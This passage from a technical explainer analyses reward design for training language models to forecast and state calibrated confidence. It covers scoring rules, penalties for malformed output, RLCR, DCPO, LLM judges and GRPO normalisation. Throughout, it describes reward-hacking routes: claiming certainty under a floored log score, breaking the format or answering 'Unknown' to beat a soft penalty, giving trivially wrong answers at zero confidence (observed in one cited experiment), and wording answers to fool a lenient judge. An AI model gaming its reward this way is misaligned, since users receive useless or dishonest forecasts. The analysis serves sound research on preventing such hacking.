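Results also vary with the random seed used in training. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three seeds each. The Brier scores ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670 with the log reward and from 0.1635 to 0.1682 with the Brier reward. Runs that differed only in seed were therefore up to 0.0047 apart, more than the 0.0032 gap between the best and fourth-best rules in the table. The log reward had a slightly better average score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, so the main comparison is weak evidence that the Brier reward gives more accurate forecasts.

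The log reward's advantage in calibration looks more robust. Its ECE averaged 0.043 over the three seeds, compared with 0.066 for the Brier reward. The results still overlap, since the worst log run (0.063) had a higher ECE than the best Brier run (0.059).

The two rewards also seem to produce different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues applied their decomposition into bias, information and noise to the repeated runs, and estimate that the Brier reward gained 2.5% of the Brier score through better information but lost 2.3% through noise and 1.2% through bias. The average AUC-ROC was the same for both rewards, presumably because the noise worsened the ranking about as much as the better information improved it. If the estimates are right, the model trained on the Brier score may suit users who average many forecasts.

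The model trained with the Beta(8,8) score did worst of the five trained models, even when Turtel and colleagues evaluated them all with that score. It scored −0.1113, while the model trained on the Brier score did best, with −0.1078, so the poor result isn't due to Beta(8,8) setting a different goal. The weights above may explain it. Almost three quarters of the questions resolved no, so many of the right forecasts probably lie well below 0.5, where Beta(8,8) gives errors very little weight. The model also wrote about seven times as many tokens per forecast as the one trained with the spherical score, but the additional computation didn't make up for the weak training signal.

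All five runs used the same learning rate, although the rules produce rewards of different sizes. A rule that did badly might do better with settings tuned for it. Turtel and colleagues also clipped every report to between 0.001 and 0.999, which kept log rewards no lower than about −6.9, so their results don't show how the log score behaves without a limit.

### Floors under the log score

The log score gives an infinite penalty when a model assigns probability 0 to an event that then happens. Training can't use an infinite penalty, so every practical version limits it, and only some ways of doing this keep the rule proper.

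In its experiments with log rewards, *AlphaBet* uses the reward log max(p_y, 0.001), where p_y is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This sets a floor of 0.001 on that probability. Suppose the target is 0.0005. If the event happens, an honest report and a report of 0 both earn log 0.001 ≈ −6.9, because the floor applies to both. If it doesn't happen, the honest report earns log 0.9995 ≈ −0.0005 and the report of 0 earns 0. Reporting 0 therefore never scores worse than reporting honestly, and its expected score is about 0.0005 higher.

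The same argument works for any floor ε and any target δ below it. In *AlphaBet*'s general counterexample, claiming certainty beats the truth by

−(1 − δ) log(1 − δ),

which is always positive and roughly equal to δ.

With a floor of 0.001, reporting 0 has a better expected score than reporting the truth for every target below about 0.0027, so the damage extends somewhat above the floor. If the target is 0.002, for example, an honest forecaster scores −6.2 when the event happens, while one who reports 0 scores −6.9. But the event happens so rarely that this advantage doesn't make up for the honest forecaster's small loss when it doesn't happen, and reporting 0 has the better expected score by 0.0006.

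Clipping the report itself avoids the problem. If the software raises any report below 0.001 to 0.001 before scoring it, reports of 0 and 0.0005 both earn log 0.999 when the event doesn't happen, so a model that believes the probability is 0.0005 gains nothing by reporting 0. The rule is still proper, but not strictly proper, because all reports from 0 to 0.001 earn the same score. Turtel and colleagues clip reports this way, as do Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) in *Rewarding Doubt*, where a model rates its confidence in its answers to factual questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

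With a floor of 0.001, a model gains at most about 0.001 nats by falsely claiming certainty on a yes-or-no question, far less than the noise from a single outcome. The problem may matter more for questions with many possible answers, because the floored score rewards writing 0 for every sufficiently unlikely outcome. *AlphaBet*'s training events have 5.5 possible outcomes on average. *AlphaBet* uses the Brier score, which needs no floor, in its main runs.

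### The price of a missing forecast

A malformed output contains no valid probability, so the scoring rule can't be applied and the trainer has to choose a reward. The table compares several choices.

| Source | Reward for a valid report | Reward for malformed output |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, "strict" | −(p − y)² | −1 |
| Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, "soft" | −(p − y)² | −0.25 |
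| Han and colleagues (FutureWorld) | −(p − y)² | −1 |
| Thinking Machines (*Forecasting with RL*) | 1 − (p − y)² | 0 |
| Turtel and colleagues, log reward | log score, at least −6.9 | −8 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | log score, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1 | −3 |

Han and colleagues effectively use the same penalty as Thinking Machines, since their rewards differ only by a constant. Both score a malformed output as if it were a completely certain forecast that turned out wrong. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used their strict version for training and their soft version for evaluation, although their description also lists −0.25 as a training reward.

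A model scores better by breaking the format if the expected loss of a valid answer is higher than the loss for a malformed one. A penalty of −1 prevents this, because no valid answer can have a Brier loss above 1.

Under a penalty of −0.25, an overconfident forecaster can gain by leaving out the number. A calibrated forecaster can't, because an honest report of q has an expected loss of q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25. A report of 0.5 always has a loss of exactly 0.25, so a malformed output scores the same as a report of 0.5. A model therefore gains by breaking the format whenever its usual report is further from the target than 0.5 is. In the tariff example, where the target is 0.7, a model that reports 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.25, the same as for a malformed output. One that reports 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.21 + 0.0625 = 0.2725 and would do better to leave out the number.

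A model that expects a higher reward from an invalid answer than from reporting 0.95 would expect an even higher one from reporting 0.7, so the optimum is unaffected. But a policy gradient reinforces the rollouts that score better than the rest of their group. If all the valid rollouts report 0.95, the invalid one has the highest expected reward, and the model may learn to stop giving valid answers before it learns to be less confident.

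The soft penalty also gives a noisy signal to a model that is already honest. If the target is 0.7 and the model reports 0.7, a malformed output would score 0.16 lower than that report when the event happens and 0.24 higher when it doesn't, which is only 0.04 lower on average. When the target is 0.5, the average difference is zero, so the reward doesn't favor an honest 0.5 over a malformed output. With a penalty of −1, a valid report scores higher than a malformed output on every question unless the report is certain and wrong.

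A very large penalty for malformed outputs can also reinforce poor forecasts. Suppose six rollouts in a group report 0.7, one reports 0.6, one is malformed, and the event happens. The 0.6 forecast is the worst of the valid ones, and under the Brier reward its advantage would be −0.06 if the malformed output were left out. Including that output with a reward of −1 lowers the group's mean enough to raise the advantage to +0.05. Under the log reward with a penalty of −8, the advantage rises from −0.13 to +0.82. The update for this group therefore reinforces every valid forecast, including the worst, and mostly teaches the model to write a number.

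Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties for invalid outputs are larger relative to the group mean under some scoring rules than others. They don't expect this to affect their comparison much, because invalid outputs were rare. No model left out more than 0.27% of its forecasts in the final evaluation.

However, even rare malformed answers can affect a published score. When Thinking Machines tested its recipe on the model GLM-5.3, the share of malformed answers fell from 1.4% before training to 0.05% after 16 steps, while the average validation reward rose from 0.795 to 0.825. If that average counts malformed answers as 0, the average for valid answers rose only from 0.806 to 0.826, and about a third of the early gain came from learning the format.

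*AlphaBet* gives an invalid forecast the worst possible score, which is 2 on its multi-outcome Brier scale. In one of its comparison runs, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were invalid, and these accounted for 0.076 of the run's average Brier score of 0.763. To keep invalid forecasts from distorting its comparison of training methods, *AlphaBet* also scores pairs of models on only the forecasts where both gave a valid answer.

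### Format penalties

Some answers are only partly wrong, such as a list of probabilities that adds up to 1.2. *AlphaBet* rescales these probabilities to score them, and adds a separate penalty for the mistake. It checks whether the answer is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), whether all the values are numbers, and whether they add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. In the version without a notebook, each failed check subtracts a third of a point, and calls to tools that don't exist subtract up to another half point. These penalties are large compared with the total improvement from training, which was 0.105 in Brier score on the main test set.

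*AlphaBet* proves that such a penalty leaves the optimum unchanged if some optimal forecaster can pass every check. Let J_forecast be a policy's expected forecasting score, let J_train be the same score with the format penalty included, and let π* be an optimal forecaster that passes every check. For any policy π,

J_train(π) ≤ J_forecast(π) ≤ J_forecast(π*) = J_train(π*).

The first step holds because the penalty can only lower the reward, the second because π* is an optimal forecaster, and the third because π* incurs no penalty. So no policy can earn a higher total reward than π*. For any policy that matches π*'s total reward, both inequalities must be equalities, which means that the policy forecasts optimally and never breaks the format.

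The assumption can fail if the required format makes good forecasting harder. For example, if the rules allow only a short answer but the best forecast on some questions needs a long argument, no policy can both follow the format and forecast as well as possible. The trained model will then trade forecast quality against following the format.

*AlphaBet* also warns that the proof applies only to the optimum. The penalty still changes the gradients, and the total reward can rise without the forecasts improving. If a model's average format penalty falls by 0.10 while its Brier loss rises by 0.05, the total reward improves and training reinforces the change. This is most likely early in training, when the model still makes many formatting mistakes.

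The proof covers any penalty that an optimal forecaster can avoid completely. It doesn't cover a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which an optimal forecaster generally can't avoid, or a bonus for a correct free-form answer, which may conflict with the forecasting score.

### Penalties for gibberish and missing explanations

The scoring rule depends only on the reported probability and the outcome, so nonsense followed by a good number earns the full reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The model switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence in an answer about whether the quarterback Patrick Mahomes would reach a rushing threshold in the Super Bowl. Other answers contained broken words and unfinished phrases.

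They responded by adding an automatic scorer to the reward. It subtracts separate penalties proportional to the shares of out-of-place foreign text and gibberish. It also subtracts a fixed penalty if the reasoning doesn't explain the final answer, and can add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. Gibberish was less common in a model trained with these guardrails on a larger set of questions, though some broken phrases remained.

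Turtel, Franklin and colleagues write that a formatting error or a missing field sets the reward to zero. Zero is the worst reward on the scale that Thinking Machines uses, but on the negative Brier scale it is the best, the same as for a perfect forecast. Setting the reward to zero therefore penalizes these errors only on a scale where valid forecasts earn more than zero.

The penalties for gibberish and missing explanations meet the condition of *AlphaBet*'s proof as long as an optimal forecaster can explain itself in clear English. The bonus for good explanations is equivalent to the maximum bonus minus a penalty for falling short, so it also meets the condition if honest forecasts can earn the full bonus. But if the scorer gives higher marks to explanations that argue firmly for one side, a model that believes the probability is 0.7 can score better by confidently arguing for 0.9. Exaggerating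 adds only 0.04 to its expected Brier loss, so even a small bonus could outweigh it.

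## How is a forecast scored when the model also chooses the answer?

An open question, unlike a yes-or-no question, lets the model choose the event it forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generates open questions from news articles, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model writes a name and its confidence in that name, such as "Yulia Svyrydenko, 0.6". The scored event is that the model's answer is right. The report p is the stated confidence, y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the target q is the probability that the answer is right.

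For any given answer, p = q is still the best report under a strictly proper rule. But q varies between answers, and the rule may give a higher expected reward for an unlikely answer than for a likely one.

### Answers that are sure to be wrong

When the negative Brier score is the only reward, a model that reports its true probability q of being correct has an expected reward of −q(1 − q). If Svyrydenko has a 60% chance of being the correct answer, naming her with a confidence of 0.6 earns −0.24 on average. Naming Taras Shevchenko, a poet who died in 1861, with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest possible reward. A model can therefore maximize its reward and be perfectly calibrated while giving only useless answers.

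The table gives the expected reward of an honest model under three rewards. "Correctness" adds 1 if the answer is right.

| Chance that the answer is right, q | Brier only: −q(1 − q) | Correctness + Brier: q² | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

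The problem in the "Brier only" column has occurred in practice. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a model that answered 63% of a set of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier term alone. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

One way to prevent this is to train the model's stated confidence without training its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model answer first, then treat that answer as fixed and train only the tokens that state the confidence. On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The method works well when the model's answers have no room to improve, but it doesn't teach the model to find better ones.

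### Adding a reward for being right

To train the answer and the confidence together, Damani and colleagues use the reward

y − (p − y)²,

which is the correctness reward plus the negative Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its expected reward is

q − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² = q² − (p − q)².

For any given answer, the best probability p to report is q, the true probability that the answer is right. The expected score is then q², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The paper's main theorem consists of these two results, which together mean that the optimal policy is to give the most likely answer and report its true probability.

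The theorem extends to other scoring rules if the reward for correctness is large enough. Suppose a right answer earns λ on top of the score S(p, y). An honest model then expects λq + G(q), where G is the curve from the first section that shows an honest forecaster's expected score. The slope of G at q is S(q, 1) − S(q, 0), so the total never falls as q rises if

λ ≥ S(q, 0) − S(q, 1) for every q.

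G is convex, so its slope is lowest at q = 0 and we only need to check the condition there. Under the Brier score, a report of 0 earns 0 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. The difference is 1, so λ = 1 is the smallest value that satisfies the condition.

Under the log score, a report of 0 scores minus infinity if the answer is right, so no finite λ is large enough to always favor the most likely answer. With λ = 1, an answer that is sure to be wrong gets 0, which is more than the expected reward of about −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right. It also beats every other answer with less than about a 65% chance. Clipping the reports, as in the previous section, bounds the log score. If they stay between 0.001 and 0.999, two scores can differ by at most log 999 ≈ 6.9, so a λ of 7 restores the incentive to give the most likely answer.

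Damani and colleagues compared the log score with the Brier score on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was unsure. With correctness plus the log score, the model answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was zero. With correctness plus the Brier score, it predicted the draw and was right 34.4% of the time.

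On HotpotQA, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. One likely reason the log version didn't collapse is that the prompt gave the model no way to avoid answering. Another is that its expected reward falls as q, the probability of a correct answer, rises to about 0.27, but increases with q after that. A model that is already right more often than this therefore earns more reward from small improvements in accuracy.

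Chandak and colleagues derive the same reward as RLCR from the Brier score for questions with many possible answers, which adds up the squared errors over all of them. They treat the model as giving probability p to its own answer and 0 to every other. If the answer is right, the loss is (1 − p)². If it is wrong, the loss is p² for the chosen answer plus 1 for the true answer. Subtracting these losses from 1 gives the RLCR reward, so the correctness term is equivalent to a penalty for giving the true answer no probability. The format doesn't record how the model would divide the remaining probability, so a forecast of "Svyrydenko, 0.6" doesn't show which other candidates the model considers likely.

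### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed neither, one or both of these, each for a third of the questions, so that the model couldn't answer some questions with certainty.

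They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone. They also trained a separate classifier of the same size to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The last two columns give averages over six other question sets, on subjects from trivia to graduate-level science.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier loss | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
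|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and removed most of the calibration error. Much of the improvement in the Brier loss comes from correcting general overconfidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported a confidence of 0.621 would have a Brier loss of 0.235, close to RLCR's 0.21. The model trained with RLCR also learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but only moderately well (AUROC 0.69). On the other question sets, its ECE was still high, at 0.21.

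The reward improves calibration more than an instruction to think about uncertainty does. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only on correctness to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without writing such an analysis.

In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR matched correctness-only training in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier had the same ECE but a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR closed the AUROC gap after a short phase of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy on subjects outside mathematics then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model had begun to put arbitrary numbers in its answers to non-mathematical questions, and a one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

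### Why a model may prefer "Unknown"

The RLCR reward favours the most likely answer, but only weakly when every answer is unlikely. At the same confidence p, a right answer scores 2p more than a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.05, this difference is 0.1, compared with 1 under the correctness reward alone.

Chandak and colleagues suspected that this would discourage guesses on hard questions, and trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards. They confusingly use "Brier score" to mean the whole RLCR reward, which already includes a correctness term, so their combined reward counts correctness twice.

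| Reward | Name in the paper | Expected reward if honest | Advantage of a right answer at confidence p | Share of "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | Accuracy | q | 1 | Not reported |
| y − (p − y)² | Brier score | q² | 2p | About 40% |
| 2y − (p − y)² | Accuracy + Brier score | q + q² | 1 + 2p | About 4% |

Rewarding accuracy alone gave the model no incentive to report its confidence honestly. This model's average RLCR reward on the validation questions was negative, so it would have scored better by reporting a confidence of 0 every time. With the RLCR reward, the model often answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0. The combined reward gave higher accuracy than the RLCR reward and about the same calibration-sensitive score. The validation set contained only 207 questions, so small differences could be due to chance, but the drop in "Unknown" answers from 40% to 4% is too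 large for that.

At the optimum, none of the rewards favours "Unknown" over a real guess. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected RLCR reward of 0.0025 if the model reports 0.05, while "Unknown" earns 0. But if the model reports p and the true probability is q, the expected reward is p(2q − p), which is negative whenever the report is more than twice the true probability. If the model reports 0.15 for the same guess, the expected reward is −0.0075, so "Unknown" would score better. As with malformed outputs under the soft penalty, an overconfident model may learn to answer "Unknown" before it learns to lower its confidence, and once it stops guessing, its rollouts contain no correct guesses for training to reinforce.

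The second correctness term prevents this in most cases. The same overconfident guess now has an expected reward of 0.05 − 0.0075 = 0.0425. The best report is still p = q, because the extra term doesn't depend on the report. For yes-or-no questions, where the question fixes the event, Chandak and colleagues use the ordinary Brier reward.

### Deciding whether the answer is right

Computing the reward for an open question requires deciding whether the answer matches the recorded outcome. "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same person, but an exact text comparison would treat them as different answers. Damani and colleagues use exact comparison when training on HotpotQA. Bani-Harouni and colleagues instead measure the word overlap between the two answers and accept an answer if the F1 score exceeds 0.5. This tolerates a missing middle name, but it would also accept "King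 George V" for "King George VI", since two of the three words match.

Chandak and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether the answer is correct. During training, Qwen3-4B compares the model's answer with the reference answer, under instructions to be strict but to allow common aliases and differences in capitalisation. For evaluation they switch to a different judge, Llama 4 Scout, so that a model doesn't benefit from having learned to exploit the first judge's weaknesses. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them right in at least 95% of cases.

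The scoring rule grades confidence against the judge's verdict, so the model learns to predict the verdict. Suppose the judge rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones. An answer that is right with probability q then receives a favourable verdict with probability

b + (1 − a − b)q.

If both error rates are 3%, the best probability to report is 0.69 when the true probability is 0.7, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. The reports move slightly towards 0.5, but the most likely answer still has the highest expected score.

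The judge's errors matter more on hard questions. If a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the judge accepts 19 right answers and 4 wrong ones. About one in six of the answers that training reinforces is then wrong.

The judge's most damaging errors are those the model can cause through its wording. Suppose the two favourites for prime minister have chances of 0.40 and 0.35, and a lenient judge accepts an answer that names both. The judge will mark that answer correct 75% of the time, so its expected RLCR reward is 0.75² ≈ 0.56, compared with 0.16 for naming only the favourite. Chandak and colleagues' questions specify the answer's format, such as one person's full name, which makes double answers easier to reject. A separate judge for evaluation exposes this exploitation only if it doesn't share the first judge's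 weakness.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in different directions?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions when a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right answers more frequent, which raises the model's average confidence on the question. Improving calibration requires lowering that average, because the model is already overconfident.

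The gradient result doesn't contradict the RLCR theorem, because it concerns a single update to a policy that is not yet optimal. Under the theorem, the policy with the highest expected reward still gives the most likely answer with an honest confidence, even if the gradients conflict during training. Such a conflict could slow training or leave it stuck at a worse policy.

However, the proof also depends on treating accuracy as a constant in the calibration loss. Suppose half of the rollouts are right with confidence 0.9, and half are wrong with confidence 0.7. Average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 0.30. If training raises the share of right rollouts to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.82 and accuracy to 0.60, so the gap shrinks to 0.22. The proof counts only the rise in confidence. If we count both, moving probability from wrong rollouts to right ones never widens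 an overconfident model's gap, because average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy.

RLCR also scores each answer separately instead of comparing averages. At the same confidence p, the Brier term gives a right answer 2p − 1 more than a wrong one. This difference is positive when p is above 0.5, so the Brier term then strengthens the incentive to be right. When p is below 0.5, the Brier term favors wrong answers, but the correctness term outweighs it, leaving a total difference of 2p, as in the "Unknown" example. Overconfidence therefore doesn't create a conflict between the two terms. RLCR's weakness is that on hard questions, where p is low, a right answer earns only slightly more than a wrong one.

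Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), rewards the reasoning and the answer only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for calibration. Unlike *Rewarding Doubt*, it continues to improve the answers while it trains the confidence. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The averages cover five benchmarks, including MATH-500 and the much harder AIME 2024, a school competition. For the model trained only on correctness, the ECE uses the probability of the generated text as the confidence.

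| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 60.4% | 0.248 | 90.4% | 42.5% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 90.2% | 32.8% |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. DCPO was also usually more accurate than RLCR on programming problems and with two other models.

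These results are good evidence that separate rewards can help, but they don't show that the conflict in the proof is why. RLCR lost almost nothing on MATH-500 but nearly ten points on AIME 2024, and the weaker signal at low confidence could also explain that difference. Ma and colleagues averaged four runs, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points.

DCPO's calibration reward isn't a proper score. It is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in the group. Suppose 70% of the group's answers are right and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median target, so the best report is 0.85, even though the chance of being right is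 0.7. With squared error, the best report would be the mean target, 0.7. The paper's theorem on the optimality of separate training assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover DCPO's reward.

Ma and colleagues include the group's accuracy in the target because it is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong result. In mathematics, rollouts on the same problem often reach different answers, so their accuracy indicates how reliably the model solves it. But in forecasting, all eight rollouts may name the same favourite for prime minister, so they are all right or all wrong, and the group's accuracy is as noisy as a single outcome.

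## Does the learning algorithm keep the incentive that the scoring rule sets?

A strictly proper score makes the target probability q the best report, but a model learns from the score only through its updates. The updates keep the incentive if, averaged over rollouts and outcomes, they point along the gradient of the expected score. Before using the rewards, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which preserves the incentive, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which can drive a forecaster to complete certainty.

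### Subtracting the group mean

In a group of G rollouts, a rollout's reward minus the group's mean is (G − 1)/G times its RLOO advantage, which gives an unbiased gradient. On average, therefore,

expected update = (1 − 1/G) × gradient of the expected score.

With eight rollouts, the average step is 12.5% shorter and its direction is unchanged.

The argument requires that a rollout's reward not depend on the other rollouts. A trainer might break this condition by giving every rollout in a group the score of the group's average forecast, because users will average several answers. Subtracting the mean reward would then set every advantage to zero. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyse such rewards and instead credit each response in proportion to the change it causes in the group's mean reward. If an event happens and two rollouts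 report 0.4 and 1.0, their average of 0.7 scores −0.09. The group would have scored 0 without the report of 0.4 and −0.36 without the report of 1.0, so the report of 0.4 gets negative credit and the report of 1.0 gets positive credit.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

In the earlier example, with three equally likely reports and a target of 0.7, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.10 if the tariff announcement comes and 0.23 if it doesn't. Dividing each advantage by the standard deviation for that outcome gives the values in the following table.

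| Report | Divided advantage if yes | Divided advantage if no | Expected, with division | Expected, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.34 | +1.16 | −0.59 | −0.013 |
| 0.7 | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.027 |
| 0.9 | +1.07 | −1.28 | +0.36 | −0.013 |

Without the division, a report of 0.9 loses almost three times as much when the outcome is no as it gains when the outcome is yes. The division makes the loss and the gain nearly equal. Since yes is the more common outcome, 0.9 has the highest expected advantage with the division.

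*AlphaBet* derives the general result. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group when outcome k occurs, and let ε be the small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero. The division gives outcome k a weight of 1/(σₖ + ε). Up to the size of the step, the expected update is then the one that the original score would produce if outcome k had the probability

q̃ₖ = [qₖ/(σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [qⱼ/(σⱼ + ε)].

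Under a strictly proper rule, the update therefore favours reporting q̃, which equals q only if the rewards vary equally under every outcome.

For a yes-or-no question, we can work out the spreads. Let the reports cluster around m with a small standard deviation s. Near m, the Brier reward has a slope of 2(1 − m) if the event happens and −2m if it doesn't, so the two spreads are about 2(1 − m)s and 2ms. Inserting them gives

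q̃ = qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − m)).

If q is 0.7 and the model honestly reports 0.7, the effective target is 0.845. Once the reports reach 0.845, the target moves to 0.93, then to 0.97, and on towards 1. The odds of the effective target are the odds of q times the odds of m, so no report between 0 and 1 is stable unless q is 0.5. In that case the effective target equals m, and training does not change the reports.

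The reason becomes clearer if we look at the advantages themselves. After a yes, a report p in such a group has a divided advantage of about (p − m)/s, and after a no it has −(p − m)/s. The expected advantage is therefore

(2q − 1)(p − m)/s.

Apart from its scale and a constant, this is the linear reward from the first section, which favours a forecast of 0 or 1, whichever is closer to the target. Switching to another proper rule doesn't help. Any smooth proper rule has a slope at m of w(m)(1 − m) if the event happens and −w(m)m if it doesn't, and the weight w(m) cancels when we compare the two.

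These formulas assume a large group, a small spread of reports and a negligible ε. If the rewards varied by much less than ε, GRPO would be dividing by a constant and the distortion would disappear, but *AlphaBet* sets ε to one millionth, far below the spread in a group with ordinary disagreement. The distortion also occurs in small groups. With two rollouts, as Gao and colleagues note, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward, so GRPO favours the higher report whenever the event happens, the same ranking of pairs that made DPO favour exaggeration.

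The spread of the model's reports matters more. If they cover the whole scale evenly, the two standard deviations are equal by symmetry. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages for a target of 0.7 under three policies. Dividing by the standard deviation did little harm when reports were evenly spread, but it overestimated the advantages of overconfident reports when reports were concentrated around 0.7. The error was larger still when the reports were already overconfident. So the distortion grows as training makes the model more consistent.

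With three or more outcomes, the distortion may not be overconfidence. For example, if the outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spread of the rewards is twice as large when the first occurs as when either of the others does, the effective target is 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. This target is flatter than the true probabilities and makes the second outcome the most likely. *AlphaBet* proves that the target becomes more extreme if likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, but they are not guaranteed to.

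The division by the standard deviation removes information that no later adjustment of the advantages can restore. Suppose a trainer triples every reward after a no. With a target of 0.7, the best report under the Brier rule falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.44. But if ε is zero, the division cancels the factor of three and GRPO computes the same advantages as before, so it can't aim at the best report in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a similar loss of information in a task where the penalty for a wrong answer rises with the confidence demanded. In any group with only two distinct rewards, a harsher penalty has no effect after the division. The paper's remedy is also to subtract the mean without dividing.

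GRPO became popular in mathematics, where dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the optimum. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) considers rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly with probability t, GRPO with large groups and a negligible ε maximises 2·arcsin(√t). This rises with t, so always answering correctly is still best. A given answer to a mathematics problem always earns the same reward, so each problem has a single standard deviation at any point in training. Dividing by it only changes the problem's weight relative to others. A forecasting question has one standard deviation if the outcome is yes and another if it is no.

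### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec ran the cleanest test, using artificial questions in 20 categories with hidden probabilities. A model trained using GRPO with division by the standard deviation learned to report 0.01 for every category with a probability below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, close to the roughly 0.24 expected from such reports if the hidden probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

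The next experiment trained Qwen3-4B to predict laboratory results. Given a gene and a pattern of gene activity described by 15 marker genes, the model had to state the probability that suppressing the gene with CRISPR would strongly affect the pattern. The test set contained only genes whose suppression the model had not seen in training. All runs used the log score and four rollouts per question.

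| Algorithm | Artificial: ECE | Artificial: AUROC | CRISPR: ECE | CRISPR: AUROC | CRISPR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Accuracy on the artificial questions was 0.75 for all four algorithms, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast is on. AUROC falls because a model that forecasts 0.99 for both a 55% event and a 95% event doesn't rank the likelier one higher.

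The CRISPR comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical damage. Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other three algorithms. They used the same training step for GRPO, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. An earlier GRPO checkpoint would probably have looked better.

*AlphaBet* repeated the comparison with real events and a far larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. It trained the model with and without the division under two rewards, keeping everything else the same. The Brier losses here can range from 0 to 2 because most questions have several outcomes.

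| Reward | Division | Brier loss (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts, of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
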